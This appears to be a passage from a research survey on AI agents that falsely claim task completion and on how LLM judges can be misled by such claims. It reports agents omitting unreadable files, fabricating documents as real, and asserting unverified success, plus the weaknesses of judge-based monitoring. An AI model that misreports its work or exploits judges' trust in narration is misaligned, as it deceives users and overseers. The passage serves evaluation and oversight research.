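When agents could not open the file containing the information they needed, they still answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the task was to download a document that did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as real in 45% of runs. GPT-5 labelled all its invented files as synthetic, but it failed to mention the unreadable file in 62.5% of runs. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

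Some of these failures are closer to omissions than to false statements. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to mention a problem. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement for three models, the rate fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Telling the agents to report problems and not to guess lowered the rate by 33 to 48 points, but it was still between 25% and 50%.

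Search agents can also stop too early. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three conditions. An answer is "underverified" if the agent settles on it when the search results contradict or fail to establish at least one condition. Without extra help, the agents gave underverified answers to between 52% and 95% of the questions.

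Underverification is much broader than overclaiming. The agent may never have mentioned the condition it failed to verify, and its answer may still be right. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent without help, 19.1% of all answers were correct but underverified. The part closest to overclaiming is the bare assertion, Ko and colleagues' term for an agent stating that a condition holds without any supporting evidence. They put this at 20% for Tongyi DeepResearch and 7% for a simpler agent built on gpt-oss-20b.

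*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The search found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of them, the agent described its own work inaccurately, for example by claiming that a feature worked when the developer immediately found that it did not.

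The 22.58% comes to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each came from a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would contain one. But the method counts only the false reports that developers challenged in the conversation. It misses cases where the developer fixed the code without comment or believed the report, so the data are weakest on the most convincing false reports.

Model developers also look for overclaiming. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues do not repeat any rates from the cards, so their account does not show how often either company finds overclaiming.

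A more recent test, *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, November 2026), had 14 models act as patient advocates in 47 simulated cases based on real ones, such as getting a walker for a patient with two insurance plans. A program checked the outcomes, and reviewers who did not know the results labelled the agents' closing summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

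The agents could usually have kept working. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent closed the case with required work unfinished, and only 219 reached the action limit. The case-closing tool prompts the agent to link each claim to evidence, but this did not prevent the false claims.

The main rates from these studies have different denominators, so ranking them would be a mistake.

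| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit claims of full coverage | Incomplete reviews | 53% |
| Guo and colleagues | Answers that do not mention an unreadable file | Tasks with a broken file reader | 63% |
| Ko and colleagues | Answers with an unsupported condition | All questions | 52–95% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate reports that a developer challenged | Episodes of developer pushback | 23% |
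| Vasudevan and colleagues | Claims of completion after an incomplete run | Clear claims of completion | 32% |

Advani's false-success rate of 36% on τ²-bench uses another denominator, all failed runs. The choice of denominator can change the rate a lot. In the patient-advocacy data, the same 233 false claims give a rate of 32% when divided by clear claims, about 22% when divided by incomplete runs and 12% when divided by all runs.

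### What a claim of completion is worth

The patient-advocacy results also give an estimate of how much a judge can learn from a final message. Agents reached all required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs (47%), and in 68% of the runs with a clear claim of completion. The claim was therefore real but weak evidence of success.

Among the runs that Vasudevan and colleagues included (they excluded a few), agents clearly claimed completion in about 53% of complete runs and 22% of incomplete ones. A claim was thus about 2.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure. If agents made claims at the same rates on harder tasks with a 10% success rate, about 79% of their claims would be false, so their final messages would deserve less trust than on easy tasks.

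Differences in how often models succeed also affect comparisons of their claims. When Claude Opus 5 claimed completion, it was right 88% of the time, against 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus completed 82% of all its runs, and Haiku only 14%. Opus's claims were more reliable because it succeeded more often, and they added little to what a judge would already expect. A completion claim from Haiku roughly doubled the chance that the run had succeeded, although the claim was still usually false.

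These figures are approximate because the summaries were hard to classify. Cohen's kappa for the first two reviewers was only 0.48, though others resolved the disagreements. About a third of the summaries mixed finished and unfinished work. The "successes" also include runs that broke the rules, so a true claim of completion does not show that the agent followed the required procedure. Of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, 254 (28%) did so improperly, for example by sharing a patient's information without consent.

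On OverclaimBench, claims of full coverage were even less reliable. There were 409 false claims, and only 366 runs opened every file, so more than half of the claims were false. A reader who saw only a report claiming full coverage would be right more often by assuming that the agent had skipped at least one file.

### Why the rates do not reveal the cause

All these studies measured agents after training. They estimate how often a failed or incomplete run ends in a misleading report, but not how graders treated such reports during training. Either explanation from the previous section could account for a high rate, whether graders rewarded false claims or training included almost no failures. Smyth and colleagues say that testing the cause was beyond the scope of their work.

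Comparing models does not isolate the cause of overclaiming. Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 differ in their training data, rewards and command-line tools, and any of these could explain the gap between their rates of explicit overclaiming.

Some agents may also lose track of what they have checked. Ko and colleagues tested this by giving search agents a running list of the conditions that the evidence did and did not support. The share of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8% for an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, but barely changed for Tongyi DeepResearch, from 52.1% to 51.4%. Poor tracking seems to explain part of the problem for some agents. It is a less convincing explanation when an agent opens one of 240 proofs and reports that it read them all.

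Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of developers' complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of complaints fell. They suggest that training may reward correct code and signs of completion more than honest reporting. But the share could also have grown because other errors declined faster. The increase was not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools separately, so some of it may reflect the growing use of command-line agents, which had a higher share of inaccurate reports throughout the data.

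The GPT-5.6 results are just as difficult to trace to training. OpenAI had already reported reducing o3's false claims by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may have helped only on impossible tasks, not on possible but tedious ones, or it may have lowered a rate that would otherwise have been even higher. Telling which would require testing the same models trained without it.

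## Changing what the judge is shown and asked

Agents often report work they did not do, so developers need judges that won't pass a run because of its closing report. The easiest changes keep the same model as judge and alter only what it is shown or asked. Researchers have tried removing the agent's prose, warning the judge about false claims, giving it a checklist and letting it reason for longer. Most of these changes helped a little at best, and some of the apparent improvement may come from judges rejecting more runs overall, whether or not the agent succeeded.

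### A catch rate without any detection

The narrowest view contains only the request and the final message. Mohammadi tested how well a judge does with this view on 400 runs from his simulated refund desk. In 100 of them, a script handles the request correctly, and the other 300 contain one fault each. He made each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run and having the desk's software replay it, so the tool results always match what the agent did.

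There are six types of fault, with 50 runs of each. Four leave the reply to the customer unchanged. In these, the agent either looks up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy, asks for the policy on a product code it invented, issues a refund without checking eligibility, or refunds more than the check authorised. In the fifth, the agent stops early and tells the customer it is looking into the matter. In the sixth, it follows the procedure correctly but adds an invented promise to its reply, such as that a courier will collect the item the next morning.

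The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024. Four fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the judge saw identical text for a faulty run and its original and could not detect the fault. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs of these types, but it flagged the originals at the same rates, so its paired discrimination (the catch rate minus the share of originals flagged) was zero for all four.

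The catch rates differed because the judge flagged reported success more often than refusals, even though its prompt explained that unseen steps are not evidence of a failure. Among correct replies, it flagged 23 of the 34 that confirmed a refund and none of the 50 that turned a customer down because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Two of the fault types can occur only in runs that end in a refund, and the judge flagged about three-quarters of those faults. The other two can occur in any run, and it flagged about a third of them.

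Two months later, Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model. Catch rates fell to 20–26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero. A developer tracking only the catch rate would have concluded that the judge had become much worse, although it had never detected any of these faults.

Separating serious faults from minor ones doesn't solve the problem. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to the wrong refund or no resolution, and 45% of those that left the outcome intact. Subtracting the rate at which it flagged the original runs lowers these figures to 39 and 5 percentage points, and all of what remains comes from the two fault types that change the reply.

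### Seeing the steps and checking them

The same model did far better when it was shown the full trajectory and told to check each step against the desk's procedure. It flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. Because both the view and the instruction had changed, Mohammadi ran all four combinations to separate their effects. The last three columns give paired discrimination.

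| Judge sees | Instruction | Correct runs flagged | Reply unchanged | Early stop | Invented promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.78 | +0.14 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.80 | +0.18 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.94 | +0.26 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.18 |

Showing the judge the agent's steps mattered more than changing its instructions. Neither instruction helped a judge that couldn't see the steps catch faults that leave no trace in the reply. Once the judge could see them, it reached +0.69 even when told to assess only the reply. It flagged every refund that the agent had issued without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. When told to check each step, it also caught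 the faults it had missed, none of which had affected the refund.

The invented promises are the closest match to a false closing report, and the wider view made little difference here. The judge could see every tool result. Its prompt included a rule that replies must assert only what the tool results support, and listed unsupported claims as a possible fault. In the original test, the step-checking judge still missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. It caught all eight runs in which the agent promised a voucher as an apology, but only one of the other 42.

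In one of the runs the judge missed, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, but the record shows no such cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented claim in its explanation and accepted it. A judge can evidently check an agent's actions carefully and still accept its final message without checking it. These results come from one small model and four invented sentences, so a larger judge might do much better.

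Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests itself. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of those runs, and in each one the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops he had planted. In the seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded as if the request had been resolved, whereas in the planted runs the agent said it was still working. The finished-sounding replies may explain the misses, but 13 runs are too few to establish this, and the same model was both agent and judge.

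### Five judges and the confident failures

Advani tested a wider range of prompts on the five judges that had done little better than guessing at telling confident failures from real successes in his customer-service runs. He changed the view or the instructions in several ways:

- He removed the agent's final message, so the record ended with the last tool result.
- He removed everything the agent wrote to the customer and kept the customer's messages, the tool calls and the tool results.
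- He added a checklist of five questions, such as whether the tool results indicated success and whether the actions matched the request.
- He told the judge to go through the run turn by turn before giving a verdict.
- He gave three of the judges the benchmark's full task specification, including the actions it expected.

The table gives the AUROC for each judge, where 0.5 is chance.

| Judge | Plain question | No final message | No agent prose | Checklist | Turn by turn | Task specification |
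|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.535 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.513 | – |

No score exceeded 0.65. Removing the final message produced the best single result, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640. It raised o3-mini's score slightly more, but only to a level that guessing could produce, and lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The five judges' average rose from 0.529 to 0.560, which is a small change for a test with about 200 runs, and Advani gives no confidence interval for it.

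Removing all of the agent's prose helped GPT-4o more than removing only the last message, but it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 less and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score below the original. If the agent's claims were the main thing misleading the judges, removing all of its prose should have helped each judge at least as much as removing the last message. The agent's earlier messages may contain useful information, such as what the customer agreed to. The differences are also small, so some could be noise.

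The checklist left the average unchanged, and having the judge read turn by turn lowered it slightly. One likely reason the checklist didn't change the average is that most of its questions are about visible signs of trouble, such as errors, refusals and missing confirmations. An agent that changes the wrong order can complete every call without an error. Only the question about whether the actions matched the request would catch this, and a judge that could answer it reliably would have little need for the other questions.

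The runs did contain usable signs of failure. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in each run, and it separated confident failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.924 even without the final message. Advani does not appear to have kept the training and test tasks separate, so the classifier may partly have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. A similar classifier scored about 0.83 when the tasks were kept separate and the closing messages were its only input. It was trained on hundreds of labelled examples, whereas the judges had none.

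Extra guidance could also push judges in opposite directions. In the AppWorld test, where a perfect judge would score 0.5, Advani also gave the three judges the user's task and a hint that an agent that only reads data can't complete a task requiring changes. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.39 to 0.54, close to the ideal. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.37 to 0.27 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.51 to 0.38, meaning that both rated false successes more favourably relative to honest failures than before.

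He also tried a sceptical wording, which warned that agents sometimes claim completion without doing the required actions. He reports no separate scores for it, only the general ceiling of 0.65. Such a warning might make a judge equally more suspicious of every run. The judge would then pass fewer false successes, but the AUROC would not change because the ranking of the runs would stay the same.

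### Warnings, rubrics and repeated verdicts

*Gaming the Judge* measured how much a warning limits the rise in false passes when a web agent narrates progress it didn't make. The standard prompt only asked whether the agent had completed the task. The warning prompt told the judge to base its decision on the actions and screenshots, and not to "blindly trust" the agent's thoughts.

| Judge | Rise in false-pass rate, standard prompt | Rise with the warning |
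|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Pixtral 12B | 36 points | 32 points |

The warning removed a third of the rise for GPT-4o and more than half for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but barely helped Pixtral.

A rubric called WebJudge worked less consistently. It has the judge list the key points a successful run must satisfy, then check the run against each one. Its prompt also contains strict rules, such as counting a price filter wider than the user's range as a failure, so any benefit may come from these rules rather than the key points. Even with the warning or the rubric, several judges' false-pass rates rose by 10 points or more.

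Another approach is to take the majority of several verdicts from the same judge. *Gaming the Judge* reports that going from 4 to 32 verdicts reduced the rise in GPT-4o's false-pass rate from 93% to 84%. These figures are probably relative to the judge's original false-pass rate of 29%, since a rise of 27 points from there is an increase of about 94%. On this reading, the 28 extra verdicts per run reduced the rise by only about 3 percentage points. Voting had a larger proportional effect when the rewritten narration sounded more confident without inventing any progress, reducing the rise from 23% to 15%.

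Majority votes help with mistakes that vary from one verdict to the next, but they can't correct a mistake that a judge makes nearly every time. When Mohammadi took a majority of three verdicts from his step-checking judge, the cost tripled and the judge missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, one more than with a single verdict. In 32 of those 42 runs, none of the three verdicts flagged a fault.

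Longer reasoning helped somewhat more. For Claude Sonnet 4, increasing the reasoning budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens cut the rise caused by invented progress from 36% to 22%, again probably in relative terms. The rise caused by merely confident narration fell from 23% to 12% at a budget of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and further increases helped less.

Removing the narration or giving a strong warning made judges up to 30–40% less likely to change a correct "failure" verdict after the rewrite, but also lowered their true-pass rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. Even when nobody had tampered with the narration, removing it lowered o4-mini's true-pass rate by about 13 points, without improving precision much across the judges. The purpose of a series of clicks may be hard to work out without the agent's explanation.

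*Gaming the Judge* concludes that the countermeasures mostly made judges stricter and did not make them better at telling real progress from invented progress. When a judge passes fewer of the runs that really succeeded, that fits the conclusion but does not prove it, because a change can make a judge both stricter and better at telling the two apart.

### A stricter threshold or better discrimination

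Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these two effects. It treats the judge as giving every run a suspicion score and flagging the runs above a threshold. Failed runs tend to score higher than successful ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes where the threshold lies. One can calculate both from two flag rates:

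d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the catch rate, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct runs the judge flags. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A lower c means a stricter judge. The formulas assume the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which is only an approximation for a language model.

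Suppose a judge catches 60% of failed runs and flags 10% of successful ones. Two new prompts both raise its catch rate to 77%.

| Prompt | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Stricter | 77% | 22% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| More discriminating | 77% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The share of successful runs flagged distinguishes the two new prompts, but the catch rate alone does not. Paired discrimination, which is the catch rate minus that share, is less clear-cut because it rises from 50 to 55 points under the stricter prompt even though d′ has not changed.

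The same calculation shows how much of the warning's effect on GPT-4o could come from making it stricter overall. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed 92% of the successful runs, 29% of the failed runs with their original narration and about 56% of the failed runs with invented progress. The last column shows what these rates would become if the warning only raised the threshold for passing by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

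| | Standard prompt | Stricter threshold only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs passed | 92% | 73% |
| Failed runs passed, original narration | 29% | 10% |
| Failed runs passed, invented progress | 56% | 28% |
| Rise caused by the invented progress | 27 points | 18 points |

Greater strictness could therefore account for the entire drop from 27 to 18 points, even if the judge gave false narration as much weight as before. The calculated loss of true passes, about 18 points, also falls within the range of 10 to 20 points that *Gaming the Judge* reports for its strongest countermeasures. The warning may have done more than make GPT-4o stricter, but a smaller rise in false passes is not enough to conclude that a judge has become harder to mislead.

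A better measure of a claim's influence is z(f₁) − z(f₀), where f₁ and f₀ are the pass rates of failed runs with and without the claim. Under the standard prompt, invented progress raised the false-pass rates of Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini by the same 7.5 points. But Claude Sonnet 4 started at 16% and o4-mini at 6%, so the shifts were about 0.28 and 0.44 standard deviations. The invented progress influenced o4-mini more, although o4-mini's strictness kept its false passes low. For GPT-4o, the shift was about 0.71 standard deviations.

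A stricter judge can still be useful, particularly in training. In the calculated example, inventing progress gains an agent 18 points under the stricter judge, down from 27. The advantage of a real success over a failure with invented progress grows from about 35 points to about 45. Both changes weaken the incentive to overclaim, even though the judge is no better at telling the runs apart. However, the agent also goes unrewarded for more of its good work. In evaluation, a stricter judge would also lower a good agent's reported success rate.

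To measure a new prompt's effect, a developer should have the judge grade the same runs under the old and new prompts, including both successes and failures with known outcomes. If the judge returns scores, the developer can adjust the thresholds until the judge passes the same share of successes under each prompt, then compare the false-pass rates. If it returns only yes-or-no verdicts, the developer can compare d′ instead, though this is less precise. The failed runs should include versions with and without a false claim of success, because a prompt could help the judge spot obvious errors without making it less trusting of confident reports.

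Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested three models as judges of 929 correct and 929 faulty mathematical solutions, using five wordings of the instructions. Before some of the verdicts, they inserted an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired an unrelated solution. Compared with unrelated text of the same length, this lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and wording.

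With the main wording, the catch rate on faulty solutions also fell, by 0.3 to 1.6 points, so the results on correct solutions alone make the judge look better than it was. The criterion, c, moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and none showed a statistically reliable change in d′. However, the test was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The leniency was still useful, since 41 of the 50 false alarms the researchers examined from one model were simply wrong.

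Their results also show the risk of testing a single wording. On one model, an earlier exchange with a real error seemed to lower false alarms by a further 3.8 points under the main wording, but the effect was not reliable under any of the other four wordings. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, changes both sensitivity and criterion, so a fair comparison of prompts should also keep temperature fixed.

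More detailed instructions may mainly make verdicts more consistent. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed prompts made judges' ratings of text less sensitive to how the prompt was phrased, but barely improved their ability to tell better texts from worse ones. A developer could easily mistake a judge's consistency for accuracy.

### Newer judges and claims of verification

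Most of the judges in these experiments are old. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer in Advani's test, dates from 2025. The newer judges that Subramanian tested on web runs were much stricter, so the effects above may differ in size for them. Warning a strict judge could do more harm than good, because it already passes few failed runs and the warning could make it reject many successful ones.

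*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges with claims that resemble an agent's report of its own checks. The judges included Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and three open-weight models. Each judge read a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, a list of candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion, and when it broke one, the reviews always contained the evidence. The prompt told the judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims.

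The researchers varied the account that came with the recommendation. Some recommendations came with no account, while the most elaborate account listed a check of every criterion and added that the assistant had re-examined one of them. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the criterion that the restaurant failed to meet. The judges still caught between 99% and 100% of the wrong recommendations on average, with or without the false claim.

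The account made the judges reject more correct recommendations. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the average false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ did not fall and c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, so the judges had become stricter rather than less able to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The false-alarm rate rose much less for the two Claude models than for the others, from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7.

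Chen and colleagues then labelled each review with the restaurant's name. The table shows false-alarm rates for the three judges that the account affected most.

| Judge | No labels, no account | No labels, elaborate account | Labels, no account | Labels, elaborate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

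With the elaborate account, the labels cut false alarms by 21 to 32 points, and the judges still caught nearly all of the errors. Without labels, the judges explained about 60% of their false alarms by saying they could not tell which restaurant a review described, an explanation that disappeared when labels were added. This suggests that the labels gave the judges information they needed. However, the catch rate was so close to 100% that it could hardly have fallen even if the judges had merely become more lenient, so the flag rates alone can't distinguish better-informed judges from more lenient ones.

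The judges' confidence did not reliably signal a wrong rejection either. Qwen3-Next's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so raising the confidence needed for a rejection would do little to stop this judge from rejecting good work. Gemma 3's confidence was more useful because it was about 16 points lower when the judge wrongly rejected a recommendation.

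The effect is the opposite of the one in *Gaming the Judge*, where false narration made judges pass more failures. Newer models may be part of the reason, but the tasks were also much easier to check, because the evidence against a wrong recommendation was always in a short set of reviews. An agent's closing report may follow hundreds of steps, and the step that contradicts it may be hard to find. The experiment also had only 19 tasks, and it can't show how much the instruction to verify claims contributed, because judges had that instruction in every condition.

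Many judge prompts contain no such instruction. One prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that also covers judges with access to the agent's environment, tells the judge to be neutral and look for errors, but does not mention that the agent's statements may be false. The prompt presents the trajectory as a single block of text.

A developer could label the agent's closing message as an unverified claim, or move it ahead of the log so that the judge reads the tool results last. Brown and colleagues' experiment with false expert notes gives some indirect support, since a note had about half as much influence when it appeared as one of the agent's turns in the middle of the run. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarising the agent's account before the judge sees it, but did not test this. Any of these changes would also need testing on successful runs, because a judge that discounts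 closing reports may reject agents whose reports are true.

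## Checking the final report against the record and rewarding accuracy

A judge can check each closing report against the record and credit only the true claims, instead of discounting every report. Developers could also use this check as a training reward if it catches enough false claims and rarely flags true ones.

### Checking the refund message claim by claim

The kettle run ends with the message "Your $60 refund has gone through and should reach your card within five days." A judge that checks claims starts by splitting this sentence into statements that could each be true or false. For each statement, it looks for the action that would have made it true and the tool result that followed, then assigns one of three labels.

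| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is for $60 | The lookup returned one $60 kettle, eligible for a refund | Supported |
| The refund has gone through | The only refund call returned an error | Contradicted |
| Refunds reach the card within five days | No tool result mentions a transfer time | Uncheckable |

The judge decides whether the agent completed the task only after checking the claims. The customer asked for a refund and the only attempt failed, so the closing message's claim of a refund is false and the run fails. A judge that decided about the task first could treat that message as evidence of a refund.

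Only tool results should count as support for a claim in the final report, because the agent's earlier narration is just more claims by the same agent. A missing action contradicts a claim only if the record is complete. If an agent says it ran the tests and a complete log contains no test run, the claim is false. But if a subagent did some of the work and its steps are not in the log, the judge can't tell whether the tests were run.

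The judge should report the accuracy of the message and the success of the task separately, because they can differ. An agent that issues store credit instead of a card refund, and says so, has failed the task but reported it accurately. Another agent might refund the card correctly but invent a courier collection in its message. Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed most inventions of this kind even though it checked every action, so the message needs a separate check.

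Claim checking also misses omissions, because it can only label claims the agent made. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, some agents wrote nothing false but didn't mention the files they had skipped. To catch this, the judge would have to list what the user asked for and check whether the agent disclosed in its message each part it left undone.

Models make mistakes when they compare claims with evidence. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested an AI system on 2,335 claims from three fact-checking datasets. It flagged 89% of the claims that the evidence contradicted or did not fully support (1,270 of 1,435), but also 33% of the supported claims (295 of 900). The claims were about subjects such as climate science, so the rates may differ for agent runs. A tool error is easier to interpret than a scientific abstract, but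 it may be hard to find among hundreds of other steps.

### A graph that links claims to evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) introduces a tool that helps human reviewers make this kind of check. It runs alongside a coding agent and copies the session's messages, tool calls and results, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. An ordinary program turns the copy into trace records, each with a link to the original transcript. A language model then groups the records into evidence nodes, such as a command with its output or a file the agent changed. It groups the nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting data, running tests or stating a conclusion.

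The model also adds labelled links between the nodes. "Produces" links a command to the file it created, "checked by" links a change to the test that covered it, and "supports" links evidence to a claim. A reviewer can follow these links from a sentence in the final report back to the original output.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. In its final status, the agent mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed that it had tested the main behaviour first and the handling of missing nodes later, after a repair. A reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim. In the other, the agent's first data-analysis script crashed, and the graph linked the crash to the repair and the successful rerun.

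Kim and colleagues did not count how many false claims reviewers catch with the graph or compare these reviewers with others who read a plain log, and neither of their examples shows the tool exposing a false report. They also warn that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. Because the agent's own messages are among the nodes, the model could link a final claim to an earlier statement by the agent instead of to a tool result. Kim and colleagues recommend replacing the model's links, wherever possible, with ones that a program can verify, like the computed list of opened files that Smyth and colleagues gave their judge.

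Checking a summary of the run could take less compute, but the summary can lose the evidence. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a model condenses each trajectory into a ledger, and a 12-billion-parameter model checks the ledger against company policies. On all eight sets of policies, this was at least as accurate as having the same model reread the trajectory, and on four it was significantly more accurate. Rereading was better when the evidence was in long command outputs or when a policy concerned the content of a message, and checking a closing report can involve both. If the ledger leaves out the failed refund call, every later check of the ledger will miss it.

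### Judges that can inspect the environment

Sometimes the record itself is misleading. If the refund tool had returned "success" but the database had saved nothing, the record would support the agent's claim. Only a judge that looked in the database would find the refund missing.

*AJ-Bench* compares judges with and without this kind of access on 155 tasks and 516 trajectories. For tasks with files, databases and office software, the researchers replay the agent's actions to restore the end state, then let the judge open files, run queries or look at the screen. For search tasks, the judge can browse the web.

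The main measure is F1, which combines precision P and the true-pass rate R as 2PR / (P + R). With tools to access the environment, GPT-5 mini's average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1, so the tools brought GPT-5 mini close to it and DeepSeek V3.2 past it.

The separate pass rates are more informative than F1, which can be hard to interpret. Half of the office runs succeeded, so a judge that passed all of them would have an F1 of 66.7, well above the 45.1 that GPT-5 mini scored on PowerPoint tasks without tools.

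| Judge and task | Failed runs passed, record only | Failed runs passed, with tools | Successful runs passed, record only | Successful runs passed, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, Excel | 37% | 9% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini, PowerPoint | 14% | 16% | 33% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini, files | 42% | 38% | 66% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Excel | 33% | 19% | 72% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, PowerPoint | 11% | 11% | 46% | 79% |
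| DeepSeek V3.2, files | 50% | 49% | 70% | 91% |

Tools helped both judges recognise more successful runs in all three kinds of task, but they cut false passes substantially only in Excel. On file tasks, DeepSeek still passed about half of the failed runs. It got much better at telling successful runs from failed ones, with its sensitivity, d′, rising from about 0.5 to 1.4, but only because it passed more of the successful ones. The office results are uncertain because they come from only 12 to 21 tasks per program.

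Most of DeepSeek's remaining errors on file tasks came after it had looked at the evidence. It misread a tool's output in about 56% of them, reasoned wrongly from correct evidence in about 37%, and failed to make a necessary check in only 5%. In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each behind. The judge found the remaining copies, considered the correct reading of the task, and still passed the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible". In another, an agent changed the wrong line and claimed to have fixed a bug. The judge focused on the agent's change and never examined the faulty line.

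The benchmark does not label the claims in closing messages, so it can't measure how many false reports either kind of judge catches. Which false reports each kind could catch in principle depends on where the evidence is.

| False claim | Evidence in the record | Evidence in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| "Your refund has gone through," after the refund call failed | Error message | No refund in the database |
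| "Your refund has gone through," after the tool wrongly reported success | None, and the log supports the claim | No refund in the database |
| "I checked your eligibility first," when the agent did not | No eligibility check in the log | Usually none |
| "A courier will collect the kettle tomorrow," when no one booked one | No booking in the log | No booking, if the judge can see the courier's system |

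A judge therefore needs both the record and the end state, and it also needs to use what it finds there. Brown and colleagues saw judges confirm the right answer and then defer to a false expert note.

### Classifiers that read the wording

A much faster approach is to use a small statistical model, like the word-count classifiers that Advani trained to tell false successes from true ones. His main classifier read only the closing messages and had an AUROC of 0.83 on new τ²-bench tasks, against 0.64 for the best judge. It took about a millisecond per run, while a judge took about four seconds.

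Advani reports an even higher AUROC, 0.95, on AppWorld, but the classifier there separated false successes from honest failures, using only the names of the calls the agent made. Those two classes differ only in the status the agent wrote to the database, which a program could read directly. The result shows that an agent's actions predict what it will report, but not that the classifier can tell a false claim of success from a true one.

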